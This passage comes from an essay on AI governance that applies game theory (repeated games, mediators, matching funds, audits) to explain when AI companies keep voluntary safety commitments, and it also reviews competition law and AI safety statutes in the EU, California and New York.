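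The practice of making safeguards conditional on rivals did spread. Anthropic included a warning to this effect in its early editions, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added clauses by April 2025, and Anthropic then devoted an appendix to the idea. The companies may have copied one another or responded independently to the same incentives. OpenAI's clause could eventually provide a better test of whether defections spread, because the company has promised to announce whenever it lowers its safeguards in response to a rival.

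### Other reasons for making the same move

Governments can help explain why companies wrote the frameworks, as well as when. According to GovAI, the frameworks have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A company that expected such rules had reason to write a framework early, either to prepare for them or to influence them, whatever its rivals did.

Customers and investors may also reward restraint. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a company might slow down to save money and present the decision as a sacrifice. Several companies facing the same costs would then slow down at about the same time without influencing one another.

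Competition for staff is different because it can cause genuine following. In an essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account because it supports his argument that Anthropic improves the industry by competing in it. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates name the practice to seem a good fit, which could give rivals a false idea of how much it matters.

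If Amodei is right, a safety practice can spread without the threat in the strict rule. A company that does not adopt it loses recruits, while its rivals continue to contribute. This works for practices that staff notice and care about, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to work for expensive safeguards that few people know about. The effect could also reverse if researchers preferred to join whichever company was building the most powerful model.

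If a company published a framework to prepare for a law, or delayed a model to save money, its rivals should not conclude from this that it would make itself worse off overall to keep others contributing. Influence is clearly the best explanation for only one of these moves, the exchange of loss curves.

### Do companies know their place?

Companies know quite well where they stand in the order of promises. When Meta published its framework in February 2025, it could see that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs and that the other Seoul signatories faced the same deadline. Old editions and announcements also remain available, so companies can see almost the whole record of promises.

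Companies know less about their place in the order of capability. A rival may have a stronger model that it uses only internally, and nobody can be sure who will reach a dangerous level next. This is closer to the uncertainty that Gallice and Monzón's theory requires. But the theory also requires a clear view of the last few moves, and companies know least about their rivals' recent internal safety decisions on such models. They can see recent promises clearly, but they also know their place in the order of promises.

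The same companies also move repeatedly, which changes the problem more than any of this. Each of Anthropic's nine editions is a move, and every new model brings further decisions about testing, security and release. With no obvious last move, companies can contribute because they care about later rounds, even if they know their exact position in the current one.

A simple repeated version of the linear game shows how much this could help. Six developers choose at the same time in each round, with a return of 3, and all stop contributing permanently once they detect a defection. Each earns 2 per round while everyone contributes, and a defector gains an extra 0.5 once. If they always detect a defection before the next round, contributing is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 20%. This condition is much easier to meet than those for developers who move only once.

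This condition is harder to meet when defections stay hidden. If the other developers detect a defection only a quarter of the time, the chance of another round must be at least 50%, and if they detect only one in ten, that chance must be at least 71%. They would notice a missing framework or a cancelled risk report within months, but they might not notice weak monitoring of internal models, since METR's reviewers recognised the extent of Anthropic's weaknesses only after reading examples that Anthropic's rivals could not see.

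## Choosing what to add when the conditions fail

A measure that repairs one of the theory's conditions can damage another. If developers publish more about their latest safety decisions, fewer contributions stay hidden, but each developer also learns more about its place in the order. The right measure therefore depends on which condition has failed. Repeated play is the easiest to use, because AI developers already interact repeatedly.

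### Repeated play

The repeated game described earlier, with six developers and a return of 3, relies on a "grim trigger", in which each developer contributes until somebody defects and then never contributes again. The 20% minimum given for the chance of another round is a minimum for the discount factor δ, which is what one unit in the next round is worth to a developer now. It depends on both the chance of another round and the developer's impatience. Contributing in every round is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), while defecting brings 2.5 once and nothing afterwards, so δ must be at least 0.2 for contributing to be worth as much as defecting.

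For other values of n and r, the minimum discount factor is (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). At a return of 2, six developers that see two earlier moves cannot sustain contributions if each moves only once, but they can in repeated play if their discount factor is at least 0.4. At a return of 1.5, the minimum is 0.6. Repeated play can therefore sustain contributions even when the return is low and developers know their positions in the sequence.

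The minimum discount factor depends heavily on how soon the others notice a defection. Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory of climate agreements, that a country that defects can expect the others to keep their promises until they observe it. If a developer can defect for k rounds before its rivals notice, δᵏ must be at least 0.2, so the minimum discount factor is 0.45 for two rounds and 0.67 for four. The delay is four rounds if companies make safety decisions every quarter and only an annual report exposes defections. If rivals notice with probability d in each round, the minimum is 1/(1 + 4d). More elaborate strategies can help only to a limited extent. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* that discounting and the precision of monitoring together limit how strong players' incentives can be.

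If rivals mistake 2% of each developer's contributions for defections, about 11% of rounds contain a false alarm, and the grim trigger ends cooperation after about nine rounds on average. Cooperation can survive false alarms if the punishment is temporary. If everyone stops for one round and then resumes, a defector gains 0.5 and loses 2 in the next round, so a discount factor of 0.25 is enough to deter defection. If rivals notice only a quarter of defections, one round of punishment is too short, but two rounds are enough at a discount factor of about 0.62.

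People seem to make this adjustment without being told to. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) found that participants who observed one another imperfectly kept cooperating and used more lenient strategies than participants with perfect information.

Rivals punish a defector only by withdrawing their own contributions, so this is still cooperation without enforcement. The cooperation fails when a developer thinks the game is nearly over. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals has little reason to care what they contribute later, and its restraint may matter most at that point.

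### Contributing in small steps

A developer that doubts its rivals will contribute can start with a small contribution and add a little more if they do the same. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), Marx and Matthews study people who can add to a project in many periods and see only the total given so far. If the horizon is long and the contributors are patient and value the project similarly, they essentially complete it in some equilibria.

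Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, explain why contributions must increase gradually when nobody can take back what they have given. The only punishment is to withhold future increases, so there must always be some increase left to withhold. In one of their examples, the ideal cooperation level for each of two players is 1, and the discount factor is 0.8. In the best symmetric equilibrium, the players start at 0.4, rise to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and approach 0.8 without reaching it. They stay below 1 because the last increases toward 1 would add almost no joint benefit, while each player would still gain by skipping them.

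In the linear game, every unit is worth the same, so contributions can approach the full amount. Suppose each of six developers plans to spend $100 million in stages, with a return of 3 and a discount factor of 0.8. A developer that skips a stage saves half of that stage's cost but loses a net $2 for every dollar in the later stages. Each stage must therefore be at least a quarter as large as the one before. The fastest schedule starts with $75 million, then $18.75 million, then $4.7 million, and so on. The schedule cannot have a final stage, because every developer would skip it, then the stage before it, and so on back to the first.

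A developer that follows this schedule would lose a net $37.5 million in the first stage if nobody joined it. If each stage is instead 90% as large as the one before, the first stage is $10 million and the loss is only $5 million, but the developers need seven stages to spend half the money. That may be too slow if models are improving quickly.

Imperfect monitoring seriously threatens such schemes. Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, shows that in a two-player game with irreversible contributions of any size, an arbitrarily small amount of smooth noise makes cooperation impossible. One interpretation is that noise partly hides a small shortfall, so only a substantial future gain can deter it. As contributions approach their maximum, too little future gain remains, so cooperation fails there and then at each earlier stage, back to the start.

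The experimental evidence also shows harm, though less starkly. *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeated public goods game in which irreversibility lowered early contributions and made the initial gap between two players last. Imperfect monitoring persistently lowered group contributions.

AI companies that invest in stages should therefore avoid targets that rivals can observe only roughly, such as "a slightly larger share of computing power". Rivals can more easily check whether a company has completed a specific step, such as moving its model weights to a more secure facility. Guéron's result concerns contributions that can be any size and noise that is smooth, so it may not apply to such steps, but they still might not work.

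Stages also benefit everyone outside the companies. Under the grim trigger, developers punish a defection by dropping safety work they would otherwise have done, which could include switching off monitoring. If they instead withhold only the next stage, the safeguards they have already built stay in place.

### A go-between that reports defections

Developers that will meet only once need another solution. *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (Nishihara, 1997) showed two decades before Gallice and Monzón that players can cooperate if they do not know the order of moves. Nishihara's players get their information differently, from a planner who, as Gallice and Monzón describe it, immediately tells everyone when somebody defects.

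*Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo, 2013) explains the idea with two prisoners and a lawyer. The lawyer attends both prisoners' negotiations and advises each to stay silent unless the other has already confessed. A prisoner who is advised to stay silent does not know whether he is first or second. If he is first and confesses, the lawyer will advise the other to confess too, but if he is second, he can confess without being punished. When he is equally likely to be first or second, he stays silent as long as his gain from confessing against a silent partner is no larger than his loss when both confess instead of both staying silent.

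The same calculation works for six developers. One that hears of no defection could be in any of the six places, and would control from six contributions in first place to one in last, including its own. On average it would control 3.5 contributions, each worth r/6 to it, so it contributes if r is at least 12/7, or about 1.71. With a window of two and no go-between, the threshold is 2.4.

Gallice and Monzón's formula gives the lower figure for a window of zero. Developers cannot reach it on their own, because they cannot punish anyone if they see nothing. The go-between makes punishment possible without telling contributors their place in the sequence. It also makes the threat of punishment credible at any return below 6, because a developer that hears of a defection cannot stop the others from hearing of it.

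At a return of 3, a developer gains 0.75 on average by contributing, compared with 0.25 under a window of two. It needs to be only 40% sure, rather than two-thirds sure, that the others will follow the rule.

No other choice of order and messages could get all six developers to contribute at a return below 12/7, because in any order a developer controls 3.5 contributions on average across the six places. *Sequential Information Design* (Doval and Ely, 2020) treats the general problem, characterising every outcome that someone could achieve by choosing the order of moves and what players learn.

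*Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* gives an example of how much the order of moves can matter. Two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 10. Both cooperate for certain only if they are equally likely to move first. If one player has a 51% chance of moving first, the other is too likely to move second, so it defects.

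An uneven order can help when one developer is more tempted to defect than the other. Suppose defecting against a cooperator gained one developer 8 instead of 5 and the other only 2. An even order would then fail, but cooperation would be possible if the more tempted developer moved first between about 62% and 71% of the time. A go-between would have to know the developers' incentives quite well to arrange this.

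The go-between would also need to learn of each safety decision soon after a company makes it. At a return of 3, it must catch at least 40% of defections, and at a return of 2, at least 80%. False reports are harmful because they make everyone stop contributing at once. If the go-between wrongly reports 10% of contributions as defections, an average of 4.7 of the six developers contribute. Nishihara (1999), in *Stability of the cooperative equilibrium in N-person prisoners' dilemma with sequential moves*, shows that the players' own slight mistakes do not destroy the equilibrium if the payoff condition holds with some margin. The margin protects the incentive to contribute, but it does not recover the contributions lost after a mistake.

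A go-between can be useful without seeing good work. *On the Resolution of Social Dilemmas* (Nishihara, 2012) focuses on dilemmas in which people can observe harmful actions but not helpful ones. AI safety is partly like this, since an accident or a leak may reveal a skipped test, while routine testing attracts little attention. A trusted body that receives employees' reports, checks them and alerts every developer at once would perform much of the go-between's role.

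The arrangement involves no enforcement as long as the go-between only passes on information. Doval and Ely also describe a game in which players can delegate their choices, where cooperation requires only that both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But a company that lets an outside body decide whether it delays a model has made a binding commitment, which is enforcement.

### Hiding places or informing the public

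The go-between gets its best results by staying silent as long as every developer so far has contributed. If it announced that five of the six developers had contributed, the sixth would know it was last and would defect. But customers, governments and researchers want this information for good reasons unrelated to developers' incentives.

One compromise is to publish the full record after every developer has decided. This works for a decision with a deadline, such as whether to adopt a particular safeguard by the end of the year. With a continuing series of model releases, however, the public might have to wait until the information was no longer useful.

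Secrecy helps less when the same companies keep interacting. *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* compares repeated games in which everyone sees the signals about past behaviour with games in which only a mediator sees them. Withholding the signals from players can improve results at a given level of patience. But if the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's well enough, the losses shrink at the same rate in both cases as players become more patient.

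The laboratory evidence for hiding companies' places in the sequence is also weak. Openness is the better choice when companies expect to deal with one another for years. Hiding their places makes more sense for a costly decision they will face only once.

### Matching funds

If safety work returns too little to developers, an outside funder can add to each contribution, as Gallice and Monzón suggest for charities. Suppose r is 2 and the threshold is 2.4. If the funder adds 20 cents to every dollar, each dollar a developer contributes pays for $1.20 of safety work, worth $2.40 to the six developers together. In general, the funder must add (threshold / r) − 1 dollars to every dollar contributed.

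If all six developers contribute one unit, the funder pays 1.2 units and each developer nets 1.4. If the funder spent 1.2 units on safety without conditions, the developers' incentives would stay the same, so they would still contribute nothing. The funder could also refund part of each contribution, and 17 cents per dollar would be enough, but the refund would reduce the developers' costs without paying for any extra safety work.

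With a match of 20 cents per dollar, a developer breaks even on a contribution only if it is certain that the others will follow the strict rule. It needs to be two-thirds sure with a 50-cent match and one-third sure with a one-dollar match. With a $2 match, it would break even with no response from the others. A funder that wants contributions to continue despite some mistrust should therefore offer well over 20 cents.

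The minimum match also depends on r, and rises to 50 cents if r is really 1.6. If r is 2 but a quarter of moves stay hidden, the minimum is 40 cents. The funder's money may also be less useful than a developer's, since outsiders cannot easily buy access to unreleased models. If a dollar from the funder does half as much good as one from a developer, the funder has to add twice as much.

The main practical danger is that companies will relabel work they were already doing. A company might move its ordinary security team into a "safety" budget and collect the matching funds. The funder can reduce this risk by paying only for specified projects whose results rivals can use, such as a public testing tool.

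Developers can decline the money without penalty, so their contributions remain voluntary. But the developers no longer provide the good by themselves. If the funder is a government, taxpayers must pay part of the cost.

### Audits that rivals can rely on

Audits are the obvious remedy for hidden or misread contributions. To support the strict rule, an auditor must confirm not only that a company followed its own procedures but also that it did the work before the relevant deadline, including on models it uses only internally. The auditor must also judge whether the work cost more than the company would have spent for its own protection, because a safeguard that pays for itself is little evidence of willingness to contribute.

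The second judgement is much harder than the first, because an auditor can check invoices and computer logs but not what the company would have done with no rivals to influence. The developers could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance which costly measures count. A certificate stating only whether a company had completed them would also reveal less about its models than a detailed report.

In repeated play, audits can be rare. With a return of 3 and a discount factor of 0.8, the grim trigger works if as few as one defection in sixteen comes to light. If rivals stop contributing for only one round after a defection, about 31% must come to light. An auditor that picked companies at random and found every defection in the companies it examined would therefore need to examine about a third of them each round. A real auditor will miss some defections, so it would have to examine more.

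Better information may change nothing if developers expect one another to defect. Camera and Casari (2018), in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, let participants pay to get information about the people they were dealing with or to create a public record of conduct. Participants used both options, but their groups cooperated no more than groups without monitoring. So audits are more promising when developers have agreed on how to respond to the results.

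Voluntary audits do not count as enforcement if the only consequence of a bad result is that rivals contribute less. Their weakness is that the audited company controls access and publication. If it can choose its auditor and suppress an unfavourable report, the audit will not reveal the defections that matter most. A contract or law could remove that control, but a penalty for refusing access would be enforcement.

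### What competition law may allow

The developers might prefer to sign an agreement instead. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products could look like an agreement to restrict output. A safety motive may not be enough to make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

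European Union law allows some agreements that restrict competition. To qualify, an agreement must bring benefits such as technical progress, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning car emissions beyond what the law required. AI developers that agree on a minimum level of safety work should therefore avoid any suggestion that nobody will exceed it.

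An agreement to delay models probably carries more legal risk than an agreement to publish testing methods, which leaves companies free to compete on products and prices. One advantage of the strict rule is that a company makes no agreement when it only watches its rivals and decides for itself how to respond. A public offer to delay if others do is less safe, because an authority might treat it as an invitation to collude. Using a go-between does not remove the risk, since competitors can form an unlawful agreement through a third party.

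Companies can ask the US Department of Justice whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. A favourable answer would help, but private parties could still sue. Only legislation could reliably protect a broad joint delay.

### What the law already requires

The EU AI Act has made some safety work mandatory for companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. They must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

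California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to a state office. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

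Whether a fine deters defection depends on how much the developer saves by defecting. At a return of 3, a company that skips $100 million of safety work comes out $50 million ahead if nobody responds. A California penalty of $1 million would barely reduce that gain. A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, so a 9% chance of the maximum would cancel the gain. The Commission would have to show that the missing work was part of the company's legal duty.

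That duty has limits. California makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company chooses most of what it promises and can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The EU Act requires companies to reduce risks but sets no numerical standard for how much. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers models that a company only uses internally.

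Neither law requires a developer to share its safety research with rivals, contribute to a common fund or delay a model simply because the whole industry is moving too fast. The promises in the Paris Call and OpenAI's proposed capability limits are also voluntary. The theory of voluntary contribution is therefore still relevant to much of the work that benefits rivals most.

The laws could still help inform developers. California's incident reports go to the state, and other developers will see only anonymised summaries. If the state could confirm a serious breach and tell every developer at once, it would resemble Nishihara's planner. The reporting duty behind the warning would be enforcement, but the warning itself would not.

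### Which measure for which failure

Most of these measures work better in combination. A match needs an audit to prevent relabelling, for example, and small stages need clear milestones.

| What has failed | What to add | What it requires | Still without enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return is below the threshold | Matching funds, at least 20 cents per dollar if r is 2 and the threshold is 2.4 | A funder that can tell new work from old | Yes, though outsiders pay part of the cost |
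| The return is too low and nobody will fund a match | A go-between, if six developers have a return of at least 1.71, or repeated play | Prompt news of defections, or patient developers | Yes |
| Developers know their place or see the whole record | Repeated play | No foreseeable last round, and defections that rivals notice quickly | Yes |
| Recent moves stay hidden | Audits or a go-between | Access to internal decisions and models | Yes, unless refusing access brings a penalty |
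| Rivals misread contributions | Agreed milestones and short punishments | A common list of what counts | Yes |
| Developers doubt that others will follow | Small stages or a larger match | Visible progress and no final stage, or more outside money | Yes |
| One developer will not contribute and endangers everyone | Binding law | A clear duty and a penalty larger than the gain from defecting | No |
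| A developer expects no later round | Binding law, or a contract that competition law permits | A penalty that still matters to a company far ahead of its rivals | No |
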